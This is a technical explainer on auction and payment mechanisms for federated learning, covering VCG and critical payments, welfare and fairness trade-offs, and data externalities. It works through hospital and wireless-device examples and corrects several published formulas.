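Their payment rule, SWAN, ties every client's payoff to total welfare, so a client who moves away from the best arrangement loses along with everyone else. If welfare is positive, each client ends up with an equal share and the platform breaks even. In the hospital example, A and C would train and B would buy. The model is worth 30 to each of them. A spends 20 on training and receives 10, C spends 10 on training and receives nothing, and B pays 10, so each ends up with 20. To set these amounts, the platform must already know what training costs each type of client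 and what the model is worth, information that auctions try to draw out.

SWAN also accounts for clients that make the model worse. In one test, five clients with 300 handwritten digits each were already training, and clients with 50 digits each joined one by one. The model's error rose until four of them had joined, then began to fall. A scheme based only on the next client's effect would have stopped adding clients too early.

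On a network of 20 Raspberry Pi computers, welfare in one setting was 352% higher than the best that ordinary federated learning could achieve, and the platform's extra spending was 93% lower. Ordinary federated learning gives the model only to clients who train it, so much of the welfare gain probably comes from clients who use the model without training it. The percentages also depend on an assumed formula in which a 5% cut in the model's error more than doubles its value.

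### Sharing the gain

Social welfare depends only on the total gain, so it can be the same whether the gains are spread among the owners or go to just one. Hospital B loses every time the company runs its auction, and fairness in repeated selection is a separate research subject. The MFG-RegretNet paper lists a related weakness, that owners who value their privacy highly may be left out, and suggests guaranteeing them minimum service or compensation.

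One idea of fairness is that each owner's benefit should match its contribution. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that a payment rule that gives each owner its Shapley value does not maximise welfare in any equilibrium where every owner contributes some but not all of its data. The Shapley value is an average that includes small groups, where an owner's data is worth more than in the full group, so the rule encourages owners to contribute too much.

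The company's market has the same problem. B's Shapley value of 29.2 exceeds its cost of 15, so B would join, and welfare would fall from 60 to 55.

Alkarmi and colleagues also adapt an older rule from the theory of public goods. It refunds each owner's costs, then charges owners according to how much they benefit from everybody's data. This rule maximises welfare, but an owner's benefit no longer matches its contribution. It also leaves no owner worse off than if it had trained alone, provided that nobody's data harms anybody else's model. The Shapley rule can leave owners worse off when their data differs.

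Economists reasonably reply to complaints about fairness that a larger total could leave everyone better off. Suppose the company has hired B and C for 20 and 15, which leaves the company with 40 and each hospital with 5. If it switches to A and C, it can pay A 25, pay C 16, and give B 6 for staying out. The company then has 43, A has 5, and B and C have 6 each, so all four are better off. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed this kind of test in 1939, which requires only that such compensation be possible. Defenders add that governments can redistribute income through taxes, and that an auctioneer has no good way to decide which owners deserve more.

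The weakness is that auctions normally pay losers nothing, so B would not get its 6. This may not matter much for companies that bid in many auctions and win some. It matters more for individuals, because a cost measured in money depends partly on income. People who are short of money may accept less for the same loss of privacy, and an auction that maximises welfare will then tend to buy privacy from them.

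### People outside the sum

The formula counts only the buyer and the owners. Patients benefit if hospital scans are read more accurately, but the sum includes their benefit only as far as the company can charge for it. If adding B to A and C would bring patients a further benefit worth more than 5, the best choice would be all three hospitals. A minimum quality, like the error limit of Li and colleagues, is a crude way to protect people the formula leaves out.

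One person's data often reveals something about other people, who lose privacy although they sold nothing. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) analyses this problem for online platforms. Some economists had argued that data markets could balance privacy against the benefits of data, and that people who give their data away must care little about privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues argue instead that data prices are low because people have less reason to protect information that other people's data already reveals.

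Suppose a platform earns 1 for each unit of information about a user, and two users have almost perfectly correlated data. User 1 values privacy at 0.5 per unit and user 2 at 3. User 1 is willing to sell, and that data tells the platform nearly everything about user 2. User 2 then has little left to protect and sells for almost nothing. User 2's data in turn reveals user 1, so user 1's price also collapses. For each unit it learns about both users, the platform gains 2 and the users lose 3.5, so welfare is −1.5. Counting only the platform's gain and user 1's loss of privacy would give a welfare gain of 1.5.

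In their general model, each user's price covers only the extra information that the user's data reveals, so it falls as other people share more. For two users with the same value of privacy v and a squared correlation of 0.9, the platform pays 0.39v in total for both users' data but 0.50v for one user's alone. The market is efficient if the data of users who value their privacy more than the platform values their data is uncorrelated with everyone else's. If their data is correlated with that of people who sell readily, and they value privacy highly enough, closing the market can raise welfare. *Data Trading with a Monopoly Social Network* (2020) likewise concludes that prices do not cancel the harm caused when one user's data reveals information about others.

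Acemoglu and colleagues still measure total welfare, but they count everyone whose information leaks, whether or not that person sold any data. They find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem these leaks create. Taxes tailored to each person would solve it but are impractical. They instead propose a mediator that removes from each person's data whatever is correlated with other people before the platform sees it.

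Federated learning probably reduces these leaks, since the buyer wants a model of a population rather than a file on each person, but it does not remove them. In *Privacy as Commodity*, the cost v·ε covers only the owner's loss of privacy. An insurer could use a model trained on volunteers' medical records to estimate the health of people who never took part, even if the noise hides each volunteer well.

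## Payments that make truthful cost bids the best choice

Owners who are paid whatever they bid will pad their bids, which can lead the auctioneer to choose the wrong set of owners. In the market with three hospitals, a padded bid from A made the company choose B and C, worth 50, over A and C, worth 60. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) concludes that the payment rule has to fix this by making truthful bids worthwhile.

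### The VCG payment

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, removes the reason for padding. The auctioneer picks the set with the greatest welfare according to the bids. Then, for each winner, it works out the best welfare it could have reached if that owner had not existed. The winner receives its own bid plus the difference:

pᵢ = bᵢ + (W − W₋ᵢ)

Here bᵢ is owner i's bid, W is the welfare of the winning set, and W₋ᵢ is the best welfare available without owner i. Without A, the company's best choice would be B and C, worth 50. Without C, it would be A and B, worth 45.

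| Hospital | Bid | Best welfare | Best welfare without it | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 15 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 60 | 45 | 25 | 15 |

The company pays 55 for a model worth 90 and keeps 35.

A winner's bid appears twice in the formula, once openly and once (with a minus sign) inside W, so it cancels:

pᵢ = v(S) − (the other winners' bids) − W₋ᵢ

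where v(S) is the value of the model that the winning set S produces. Subtracting the owner's true cost cᵢ gives its profit:

profit = [v(S) − (the other winners' bids) − cᵢ] − W₋ᵢ

W₋ᵢ depends only on other people's bids, so the owner cannot influence it. The part in square brackets is the welfare of the winning set, counted with the owner's true cost. The auctioneer maximises the same expression with the owner's bid in place of the cost, so an owner that bids its true cost gets the auctioneer to maximise the owner's own profit, whatever the others bid. Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, describe this as identifying a truthful participant's utility with total welfare. They also note that the last term can be any function of the other participants' bids, which gives a designer some freedom in setting the payments.

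A gains nothing by lying about its cost. If it bids 25, it still wins and receives 30, because 25 + (55 − 50) = 30. If it bids 31, A and C appear to be worth 49, less than the 50 for B and C, so A isn't chosen and loses its profit of 10. B can win only by bidding below 10, and it would then receive 10 for work that costs it 15.

All this assumes that the company reports its own valuation honestly. If it told the auctioneer that the model from A and C was worth 86 instead of 90, it would still hire A and C but would pay them 26 and 21, saving 8. Hospitals would have reason to worry about this if the buyer ran the auction itself. *Optimal Procurement Auction for Cooperative Production of Virtual Products* (Cong, Weng and colleagues, 2020) deals with the buying side separately. It proposes a VCG auction for the data owners, called Procurement-VCG, combined with an older mechanism by Jacques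 Crémer and Richard McLean. The older mechanism charges each buyer everything it is willing to pay by using correlations between several buyers' valuations, which don't exist in a market with a single buyer.

### When the payments exceed the model's value

Now suppose that only A and C are in the market and that their data is useless separately, perhaps because A holds the scans and C the diagnoses for the same patients. Together they produce a model worth 90. Welfare is still 60, but it would be 0 if either hospital left. Under VCG, the company therefore pays A 20 + 60 = 80 and C 10 + 60 = 70, a total of 150 for a model worth 90. Because each hospital is indispensable, each collects the whole gain of 60 on top of its cost.

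The buyer avoids a loss only if the amounts of welfare that each winner adds sum to no more than W. In the original market they sum to 10 + 15 = 25, well under 60. In the market where the hospitals need each other, they sum to 120, so the buyer makes a loss.

VCG never runs a deficit if the value an owner's data adds stays the same or falls as the group it joins grows. If the winners join one at a time, the values they add sum to the value of the full model. Each winner would add the same or less by joining last, and VCG pays it at most what it would add then. The total payments therefore cannot exceed the value of the model.

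Cong, Weng and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but they also assume that a group's data is worth at least the sum of its members' separate values. Diminishing added value implies that it is worth at most that sum, so both assumptions hold only when the values add up exactly, as if no hospital's data overlapped with or complemented any other's. Real training data is hardly ever like that. The extra assumption is unnecessary, because the conclusion follows from diminishing added value alone.

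Whether VCG is affordable depends on whether the data owners are substitutes or complements. Hospitals with similar scans are mostly substitutes. Organisations that hold different facts about the same people are often complements, and VCG is then likely to be expensive. Even where the buyer makes no loss under VCG, the payments can exceed a budget fixed in advance, so buyers with such a budget need a different auction.

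### Why the best set is hard to find

With three hospitals, the company can compare all eight possible sets. In the auction of Jiao and colleagues, owners of phones and other devices ask for particular radio channels, and two owners who want the same channel cannot both win. In their illustration, owner 1 wants channels 1, 4 and 6, owner 2 wants 2, 5 and 6, and owner 3 wants 3 and 7. Owners 1 and 2 conflict over channel 6, and owner 3 conflicts with nobody.

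The owners can be drawn as points, with a line between any two that conflict. The auctioneer must choose points with no lines between them. If all owners had the same data and negligible costs, the best choice would be the largest such set. Finding it is the maximum independent set problem, which is NP-hard. Any pattern of lines can occur in the auction, since each line could represent a separate channel, so a fast method that always solved the auction would also solve this problem. VCG requires even more computation because it must find the best set once to select the winners and once more for each winner's payment.

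Data requirements, as well as channels, can make the problem hard. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* studies organisations that each need a model accurate enough on their own data, and a planner who decides how many examples each should contribute. Even for one organisation, checking whether a given number of examples is enough is NP-hard as the number of candidate models grows.

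### VCG payments on an approximate choice

One shortcut is to select the hospitals with a fast greedy method and keep the VCG formula for the payments. In the hospital market, the greedy method first selects A, which has the largest margin on its own, at 40 against 35 for B and 30 for C. C would then add 30 in value at a cost of 10, and B would add 20 at a cost of 15, so the method selects C. It stops there because adding B would now lose 5. In this case, the greedy method finds the best set, A and C.

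Suppose A's true cost is 27. The best set is still A and C, with a welfare of 53. But A's margin on its own is 33, so the greedy method starts with B, adds C, and rejects A. Welfare is 50, and A earns nothing. If A instead bids 24, its margin appears to be 36, and the method picks A and then C. The VCG formula pays A the value of the model, minus C's bid, minus the welfare the method reaches without A, which is 90 − 10 − 50 = 30. A makes a profit of 3 by bidding below its cost.

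Nisan and Ronen give a starker example, in which buyers bid their values for a single item instead of sellers bidding their costs. Alice values the item at 2 million dollars, Bob at 1.7 million and Carol at 1 million. A faulty method gives the item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest price. If everyone bids honestly, Bob wins and pays 1 million. Alice then does better by bidding just under Bob, Bob by bidding under Alice, and so on, and sometimes Carol wins.

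VCG payments almost always fail to make truthful bidding the best strategy when a fast method that can miss the optimal outcome chooses the winners. In auctions for bundles of goods, unless P = NP, a fast method combined with VCG payments can be truthful only if it sometimes withholds an item from the only bidder who wants it. In a wide class of problems where the auctioneer minimises cost, any truthful combination that misses the optimum can, on some inputs, exceed the minimum cost by an unlimited amount.

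Several truthfulness proofs in the federated learning literature require the auction to select the optimal set of clients. The proof in *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2025) compares the set chosen after a false report with the optimal set for the true one. Replacing the optimal selection with a faster heuristic would break that step, and the auction might no longer be truthful.

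In the hospital example, A's lie raised welfare from 50 to 53, and A's profit was exactly that increase of 3. Nisan and Ronen use this observation to make the shortcut work with truthful bids. In their "second chance" mechanism, a participant reports its true cost and may also suggest another set of bids for the method to try. A would report 27 and suggest running the selection as though it had bid 24. The auctioneer compares both results using the reported costs and keeps the better one. An owner that thinks of a profitable lie can submit it as a suggestion, so it has no reason to lie in its bid. This argument is weaker than the one for VCG because it covers only lies the owner has thought of, but it seems reasonable for software that bids on a phone's behalf.

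*Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* replaces the VCG formula with a payment that covers the cost of each organisation's own examples plus a constant. The planner knows what each example costs every organisation, but relies on the organisations to report what mix of data they hold. A fast method then produces a plan whose cost is within a logarithmic factor of the cheapest. Because its costs are covered, an organisation cares only about whether the model will be accurate enough on its own data, and an honest report guarantees that it will. With two organisations, if each one's report can affect its own payment only through the plan, this is essentially the only truthful payment rule for such approximate plans. The planner has to fund the reimbursements, but can recover some of the money by setting the constants below zero.

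### Critical payments

When the only thing an owner can hide is a single number, such as its cost, there is a better solution. Roger Myerson characterised the truthful auctions for this case in 1981. Lecture notes from Brown University (2025) state the result for buyers who bid their values. For sellers who either win or lose, it comes down to two conditions:

1. **Monotonicity.** An owner that wins with some bid also wins with any lower bid, as long as the other bids stay the same.
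2. **Critical payment.** A winner receives the highest bid with which it would still have won, and a loser receives nothing.

With monotonicity, each owner faces a single threshold set by the other bids. An owner's bid then affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid, as under the second-price rule, so bidding the true cost is best.

Neither condition requires the auctioneer to choose the best set. The greedy method satisfies monotonicity because lowering a bid never moves a hospital back in the hiring order. To find A's threshold, the company reruns the greedy method without A and calculates the highest bid at which A would have been hired at each step.

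| Already hired in the rerun | Value A would add | Best rival's margin | Highest bid with which A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 35 (B) | 25 |
| B | 30 | 15 (C) | 15 |
| B and C | 25 | none | 25 |

A needs to win at only one of these steps, so its critical payment is the largest of the three figures, 25. The same calculation for C gives 0, 25 and 20, so C also receives 25. The company pays 50 in total and keeps 40, which is 5 more than under VCG.

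VCG payments are also critical payments. A's payment of 30 was the bid above which it would have lost under the optimal selection. The greedy method's threshold for A is lower, at 25, because the method doesn't always select the best hospitals. If A's cost is 27, the greedy method wrongly rejects A, and welfare is 3 lower than it could be. With critical payments, A can no longer profit by bidding 24, because it would be paid 25, which is less than its cost. The greedy method does much worse when the hospitals' data is useful only in combination. Neither hospital is then worth hiring first, so the company hires nobody and loses the gain of 60.

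Some auctions accept part of an owner's data. Lecture slides by Nisarg Shah explain the general payment rule as a critical payment for every small portion a bidder wins. Suppose the auctioneer would take all of A's data if A asked for up to 15, half if A asked for between 15 and 25, and none above 25. If A asks for its cost of 10, it sells everything. A is paid for half of its data at a rate of 25 and for the other half at a rate of 15, so it receives 12.5 + 7.5 = 20.

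### A greedy auction for wireless devices

Jiao and colleagues build their first auction on these two conditions. Each owner submits a bid and reports its amount of data, its label skew and the radio channels it needs. The auction assumes that the reported amount and skew are accurate.

1. **Group the owners by skew.** In the simulations there are ten groups, each covering a range of 0.12. The auctioneer treats everyone in a group as having the skew at the middle of its range, so an owner with a skew of 0.26 counts as having 0.30. Within a group, owners then differ only in their price, their amount of data and their channels.
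2. **Take the groups in random order.** In each group, the auctioneer first removes owners whose channels conflict with those of owners it has already hired.
3. **Rank by added welfare.** An owner's added welfare is the increase in the model's predicted value, minus the buyer's own extra cost, minus the owner's bid. The auctioneer divides this by the number of rivals with which the owner conflicts. An owner that adds 6 and blocks three others scores 2, so it ranks below one that adds 4 and blocks a single rival.
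4. **Hire the top owner, remove its rivals, and rank again.** Every new owner reduces what the others would add. The auctioneer moves to the next group when nobody with a positive score remains.
5. **Set the payments.** For each winner, the auctioneer repeats the selection in that winner's group without it and finds the highest bid with which it would still have won.

With N owners, the running time grows at most in proportion to N³. For 50 owners, N³ is 125,000, while there are about 10¹⁵ possible sets of owners.

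The published payment step appears to contain an error. The rerun has to stop when it hires an owner that wants one of the winner's channels, because the winner could not have been hired after that. The algorithm then pays the winner the bid that would have tied with that rival, and ignores any higher threshold from earlier steps. Suppose a winner with a cost of 20 could have bid up to 25 at the first step and up to 15 at the second, where the rival appears. Its critical payment is 25, but the published rule pays it 15, less than its cost. Paying the largest threshold, as the algorithm does in its other cases, corrects this. The scoring formula also needs a small fix, because an owner with no conflicts causes a division by zero unless the count includes the owner itself.

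A more serious weakness is that the ranking leaves out some of the harm that skewed data does under the buyer's own valuation. It treats all members of a group as equally skewed, so hiring another member never appears to change the average skew. In the formula for the model's value, however, a very skewed owner lowers the accuracy ceiling for all the data already bought from other groups. If a very skewed group happens to come first in the random order, the auctioneer hires from it freely. Jiao and colleagues name the random order as one reason this auction achieves limited welfare.

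They also rely on the random order to argue that an owner gains nothing by reporting a false skew, because every group has the same chance of coming first. I find this less convincing than their proof for cost bids, since an owner's prospects also depend on which rivals are in its group. An owner could exaggerate its data's skew to move to a group with weaker competition.

### The learned version

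Their second auction still hires owners one at a time, but it uses a trained neural network instead of the hand-written ranking. The network scores each remaining owner, and the one with the highest score is hired.

Channel requests are awkward input for a neural network because they are lists of labels, not quantities. Jiao and colleagues therefore represent the conflicts as a graph of points and lines and feed it to a graph neural network. Each of the network's two layers mixes every point's numbers with those of its neighbours, which gives each owner a list of 64 numbers that reflects its position among its rivals. The auction combines this list with a summary of the whole graph, the owner's radio conditions and a record of who has already been hired.

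The network learns by trial and error. In each simulated market it hires owners step by step, and its reward at each step is the resulting change in welfare. The rewards in one market add up to the welfare of the final set, so the network learns to count both the welfare an owner adds immediately and the welfare it makes possible later. The greedy ranking accounts for these later effects only crudely, by dividing by the number of rivals.

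A trained network could easily break monotonicity, for example by penalizing very low bids. The structure of the score prevents this. One part of the network can only rise with the amount of data and fall with its skew, and the score subtracts the bid multiplied by an exponential weight, which is always positive. Lowering a bid therefore always raises the owner's score, whatever the training has produced, and the auctioneer hires the owner at the same step or earlier. Critical payments then make the auction truthful about costs, whereas the network in *Privacy as Commodity* is only approximately truthful.

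Jiao and colleagues simulated markets with 50 owners. Each owner had up to 10 units of data, a skew of up to 1.2 and a request for between two and six of 100 channels. They trained the network on 5,000 markets and tested both auctions on 1,000 new ones. For comparison, they added an older truthful auction for radio spectrum, which avoids conflicts but otherwise depends only on the bids.

| Auction | Welfare | Owners hired |
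|---|---|---|
| Learned | Highest | Fewest |
| Greedy | Middle | Middle |
| Spectrum auction | Lowest | Most |

The learned auction increased welfare but reduced fairness, which the paper measures by the number of owners hired. It is better at finding the few owners who add the most, so it hires fewer. Its advantage was clearest when the buyer allowed very skewed data, because it turned away more of the owners with poor data. Dividing the owners into more groups in the greedy auction also raised welfare and reduced the number of winners.

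The comparison is fair, but the test markets came from the same distribution as the training markets. The auction would still be truthful in a real market with different owners, because truthfulness comes from the structure of the score, but the gain in welfare could be smaller. The simulations also do not compare the results with the best possible set of winners, so they cannot show how far either auction falls short of the maximum welfare. The number of winners is a poor measure of fairness. By that measure, hiring all three hospitals would be fairer than hiring only A and C, although B's data adds less than it costs.

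### Fair-VCG

Fairness can also mean that owners receive similar pay for similar data. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya credit VCG with fair incentives as well as maximum welfare, but its formula does not equalise pay. VCG pays each winner the amount needed to make truthful bidding the best choice, and that amount depends on how easily the buyer could replace the winner.

*A VCG-based Fair Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Cong, Yu and colleagues, 2020) proposes an auction, Fair-VCG, meant to reduce the unevenness while keeping bids truthful. Each owner reports the quality of its data, a figure that also rises with the amount of data, and a number that determines its cost.

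The mechanism first computes an *acceptance vector*, which gives the fraction of each owner's data to use, chosen to maximise welfare. It then computes ordinary VCG payments and adds an adjustment to each. One part of the adjustment depends only on what the other owners report, so an owner cannot influence it. The other part rises with the data quality that the owner reports. This could tempt owners to exaggerate, but the design relies on the assumption that nobody can claim better data than they have. Under that assumption, owners do best to offer all their data and report their true costs.

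Two small neural networks learn the adjustment. Training reduces a weighted sum of three penalties: one for unequal pay per unit of quality, one for leaving any owner worse off than if it had stayed out, and one for payments that exceed the revenue from the model. The networks train on random markets drawn from the server's assumed distribution of owners' data and costs, so they need no real data.

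Cong, Yu and colleagues also prove exactly when an adjustment can satisfy individual rationality and budget balance together. Let W be the best welfare for some set of owners. For each owner i, let W(i at worst) be the best welfare if that owner had the poorest data and the highest cost that the server considers possible. The two properties can hold together if and only if

sum over all owners of [W − W(i at worst)] ≤ W

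for every combination of owners that the server considers possible. The reason is that the server cannot base the adjustment on an owner's reported cost without giving it a reason to lie. The adjustment therefore has to be generous enough for the costliest version of each owner.

In the earlier example, two hospitals' data is worth 90 together and nothing separately, and plain VCG pays out 150. Suppose the company knows that A's cost is at most 30 and C's is at most 20. Welfare is 60, and it would fall to 50 if either hospital's cost rose to its limit. The two differences of 10 add up to 20, so the condition holds, as it does for any other costs below those limits. The company can deduct 50 from each VCG payment, so it pays A 30 and C 20 and keeps 40.

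If the company knew only that A's cost was at most 60 and C's at most 50, the differences would be 40 each, and their sum of 80 would exceed 60. Truthfulness would then require payments of at least 60 to A and 50 to C for a model worth 90, and no adjustment could prevent a deficit. Better information about costs can therefore eliminate the deficit. A buyer that has run similar auctions may have that information, but one new to a market probably does not.

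The tests of Fair-VCG used simulated markets with ten owners, where the model's revenue was √10 times the square root of the total accepted quality. In one market, every owner had data of quality 2, and the cost per unit of quality ran from 0.1 for the cheapest owner to 1.0 for the most expensive. The server accepted all the data of the five cheapest owners and none from the rest. Each of the five received 1.40, of which about 0.35 was the adjustment, and each rejected owner received 0.35. Because the winners' costs differed, their profits ranged from 1.20 for the cheapest to 0.40 for the most expensive.

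In another market, payments of 6.65 exceeded revenue of 6.25. Every owner had a high cost of 0.8 per unit, and data quality ranged from 0.5 to 5. The server used all the data of three owners and 45% of a fourth owner's. Because the costs were equal, it accepted owners in list order, and the owner with the best data received only the adjustment. The designers put the chance that every owner's cost is high at less than 1%.

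This loss came from the adjustment added to the ordinary VCG payments. The ordinary payments came to only 3.13, and they can never exceed revenue because the revenue formula has diminishing returns. The adjustment added another 3.53, more than half of which went to the six owners whose data the server did not use. The companion experiment with Procurement-VCG has no fairness penalty, and its training quickly reached zero violations. But its valuation formula also has diminishing returns, so an adjustment of zero would have satisfied both properties from the start. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about harder markets, where owners need each other's data.

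## Auctions that score several resources at once

In most of the auctions described so far, an owner asks a price for a fixed contribution. But an owner, such as a hospital or a person with a phone, can also choose how many examples, how much processor speed and how much bandwidth to contribute. A scoring auction lets owners bid on all of these together. The buyer announces a formula for scoring each bid, usually the value of the resources minus the price, and hires the owners with the highest scores.

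### Quality first, then price

The theory comes from government purchasing. *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (Che, 1993) models firms that bid both a price p and a quality q for a public contract. Each bid's score is s(q) − p, where s(q) is the points, measured in money, that the buyer awards for quality.

Suppose a company awards 20√q points for q thousand scans, with one point worth 1,000 euros. Each thousand scans costs a hospital 2,000 euros, and the hospital wants a score of 30.

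| Scans offered (thousands) | Points | Price that gives a score of 30 | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80 | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| 25 | 100 | 70 | 50 | **20** |
| 36 | 120 | 90 | 72 | 18 |

If the hospital aimed for a score of 35 instead, every price and profit in the table would fall by 5, and 25 thousand scans would still be the best offer. The hospital can therefore choose how many scans to offer without considering its rivals. It picks the number that maximises points minus cost, which here leaves a margin of 50, and then competes on price alone. A hospital with a cost of 2.5 per thousand scans would offer 16 thousand and have a margin of 40.

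Che compared three payment rules. In a first-score auction, the winner delivers what it bid at the price it bid. In a second-score auction, it only has to match the best losing score, and in a second-preferred-offer auction, it has to match the best losing offer's price and quality. Under the second-score rule, both hospitals do best by asking for exactly their cost. The cheaper one wins with a score of 50 against 40, so it can raise its price by 10.

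A buyer that cares only about its own profit earns more by announcing a formula that rewards quality less than the buyer really values it. Suppose the company's true value is 20√q but it awards only 16√q points. The cheaper hospital now offers 16 thousand scans at a cost of 32, its margin is 32 against its rival's 25.6, and it receives 38.4. The company's profit rises from 40 to 41.6, while welfare falls from 50 to 48. This works because a low-cost hospital's advantage grows with the amount it supplies, so buying less reduces the advantage the company has to pay for. The company must also commit to the formula, because once the bids are in it would rather rank them by true value, and hospitals that expect this will ignore the announced formula.

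Asker and Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of scoring auctions*, show that scoring beats "beauty contests", price-only auctions with a minimum quality, and auctions in which suppliers submit menus of offers. Price-only auctions are close to the least-cost designs described under "What social welfare measures". Asker and Cantillon (2010), in *Procurement when price and quality matter*, found that scoring secured a large part of the extra profit that the best possible mechanism for the buyer offers over an efficient auction. Bargaining did less well.

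### The scores and prices in FMore

Zeng and colleagues brought Che's model to federated learning in 2020 and extended it from one winner to K winners. Their auction, *FMore*, allows several formulas for the points, and the choice of formula matters a good deal. For example, suppose one device offers 0.9 of data and 0.1 of bandwidth, and another offers 0.5 of each. Both resources are measured from 0 to 1 and have a weight of 0.5.

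| Form | Points | Lopsided device | Balanced device | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.5q₁ + 0.5q₂ | 0.50 | 0.50 | Resources that replace each other, such as CPU and GPU |
| Minimum | min(0.5q₁, 0.5q₂) | 0.05 | 0.25 | Resources that are useless apart, such as computing power and bandwidth |
| Cobb–Douglas | q₁^0.5 × q₂^0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Resources that partly replace each other |

With the Cobb–Douglas form the buyer can steer the mix it receives. If an owner's cost is proportional to β₁q₁ + β₂q₂ and the exponents are α₁ and α₂, the owner does best to offer the resources in the ratio

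q₁ / q₂ = (α₁ / α₂) × (β₂ / β₁)

If bandwidth costs twice as much per unit as computing power, the buyer has to give bandwidth twice the exponent to get equal amounts of both. The exponents determine the proportions but not the quantity. Because they add up to 1 and costs are linear, doubling the offer doubles both the points and the cost, so an owner will want to offer either everything it has or nothing.

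The price is the owner's cost plus a mark-up:

p = c + ∫₀ᵘ g(x) / g(u) dx

Here c is the cost, u is the owner's margin (points minus cost), and g(u) is the probability that an owner with margin u is among the K winners. The integral runs over all the lower margins the owner might have had. A higher mark-up earns the owner more from a win but makes winning less likely, and the formula gives the mark-up that balances the two effects, provided all the other owners also use the formula.

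Suppose the owners' margins are spread evenly between 0 and 60, and one owner has a margin of 40. Its mark-up is then:

| Bidders | 1 winner | 2 winners | 3 winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 18.7 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 6.7 |

An owner's mark-up falls with the number of bidders and rises with the number of winning places. With three bidders for three places, everyone wins, so the owner asks for its whole margin. Zeng and colleagues prove that expected profit also falls with the number of bidders and rises with the number of winners.

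These figures correct an error in the published g, which leaves out the number of ways rivals can fill the places above an owner. With three bidders and three places, g should be 1 because nobody can lose, but the published formula gives 0.75 for an owner in the middle of the range. For three bidders and two places, it gives a mark-up of 20 instead of 23.3. Devices that followed it would ask for too little, though the direction of the results does not change.

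### An equilibrium is not truthfulness

Because *FMore* pays winners what they bid, an owner's best price depends on the number of rivals, the number of places and the distribution of margins. Zeng and colleagues assume that owners learn this distribution from past auctions. Under critical payments, an owner can choose its best price without knowing anything about its rivals.

Mistaken beliefs can lead to the wrong winner. Suppose ten owners compete for one place, and the best, with a margin of 40, thinks there are only three. It adds 13.3 to its cost and scores 26.7. A rival with a margin of 30 that knows there are ten adds 3 and scores 27. The rival wins, and welfare is 10 lower than if the best owner had won.

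If nobody makes such mistakes and all owners draw their costs from the same distribution, the scores rank owners in the same order as their margins, so the auction hires those with the largest margins. Zeng and colleagues prove that this maximises total surplus when the points equal the buyer's true value and this value is additive across owners. Value is not additive when owners' data overlap. For example, a score that gave each of the three hospitals points for the model it could train alone would rank A and B highest, although they are the worst pair.

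The model also assumes that one private number sets each device's cost for all its resources, so it fits a phone with a fast processor and a poor connection badly. This limit seems easier to remove, because Asker and Cantillon's theory covers suppliers with several private costs. When the score is linear in price, a supplier's bidding depends only on its largest possible margin.

The proof that owners declare their resources truthfully covers understating them but not overstating them, which is discussed under "When participants overstate their data".

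### The five-device example, reworked

The paper's example uses the minimum form with weights of 0.5. Training data ranges from 1,000 to 5,000 examples and bandwidth from 5 to 100 megabits, and the buyer rescales both to run from 0 to 1.

| Device | Examples (rescaled) | Megabits (rescaled) | Points | Price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 (0.75) | 85 (0.84) | 0.375 | 0.20 | **0.175** |
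| B | 3,000 (0.50) | 35 (0.32) | 0.158 | 0.10 | 0.058 |
| C | 3,500 (0.63) | 75 (0.74) | 0.313 | 0.18 | 0.133 |
| D | 5,000 (1.00) | 85 (0.84) | 0.421 | 0.20 | **0.221** |
| E | 5,000 (1.00) | 100 (1.00) | 0.500 | 0.20 | **0.300** |

Devices A, D and E win the three places. A is short of data, so extra bandwidth would earn it no points, while D is short of bandwidth.

The paper's text gives the winners' payments as 0.175, 0.221 and 0.300, but these are their scores. Under a first-price rule, each of the three receives its bid of 0.20, and the text does list the bids as payments for the second round. Under a second-score rule, each winner would receive the price at which its score equals C's 0.133, which is 0.24 for A, 0.29 for D and 0.37 for E.

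### How much faster the models trained

Zeng and colleagues simulated 100 devices, of which 20 won in each round. Each device's score was 25 × its data size × the share of classes it held, minus the price. They compared the auction with federated averaging's random selection and with a fixed group of devices. The networks were small, with convolutional networks of 8 and 11 layers for images and an LSTM, an older type of text network, for news headlines.

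| Task | Target accuracy | Fewer rounds than random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95% | 50% |
| Pictures of clothing | 84% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50% | 45% |
| News headlines | 46% | 68% |

They also ran the auction on a cluster of 31 computers and a server. The score was a weighted sum of computing power (0.4), bandwidth (0.3) and data (0.3). Twenty rounds on CIFAR-10 took 1,119 seconds, 38.4% less than with random selection, and accuracy reached 59.9%. Random selection needed about 17 rounds and 1,553 seconds to reach 50% accuracy, while the auction needed 8 rounds and 428 seconds. The auction's rounds were also shorter, at about 53 seconds instead of 91, so the gain came from both faster machines and better data.

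The result is plausible, but it is from 2020, and 59.9% is low for CIFAR-10, where networks trained on pooled data had already passed 95%. Random selection is also a weak baseline because it ignores what each device holds. The tests therefore show that devices with more data, more classes and faster hardware train a model sooner, but not that the buyer got good value, because the paper does not compare the auction's spending with another payment scheme's.

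When each device holds little data, always choosing the highest-scoring devices may make the model overfit to the same few winners. Zeng and colleagues propose going through the devices in order of score and accepting each with some probability ψ. This brings in more varied data but slows training. With ψ at 0.3, the model reached only 85% accuracy, a level it reached by the 11th round with ψ at 0.9.

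### Bidding against a deadline

In *FMore* the data owner supplies its own bandwidth, whereas in the auction of Le and colleagues the buyer provides the bandwidth and each phone requests a share of the base station's radio channels and antennas. The bid also states the phone's local accuracy, ε, but not its processor speed or transmission power, which affect the auction only through the cost the phone claims.

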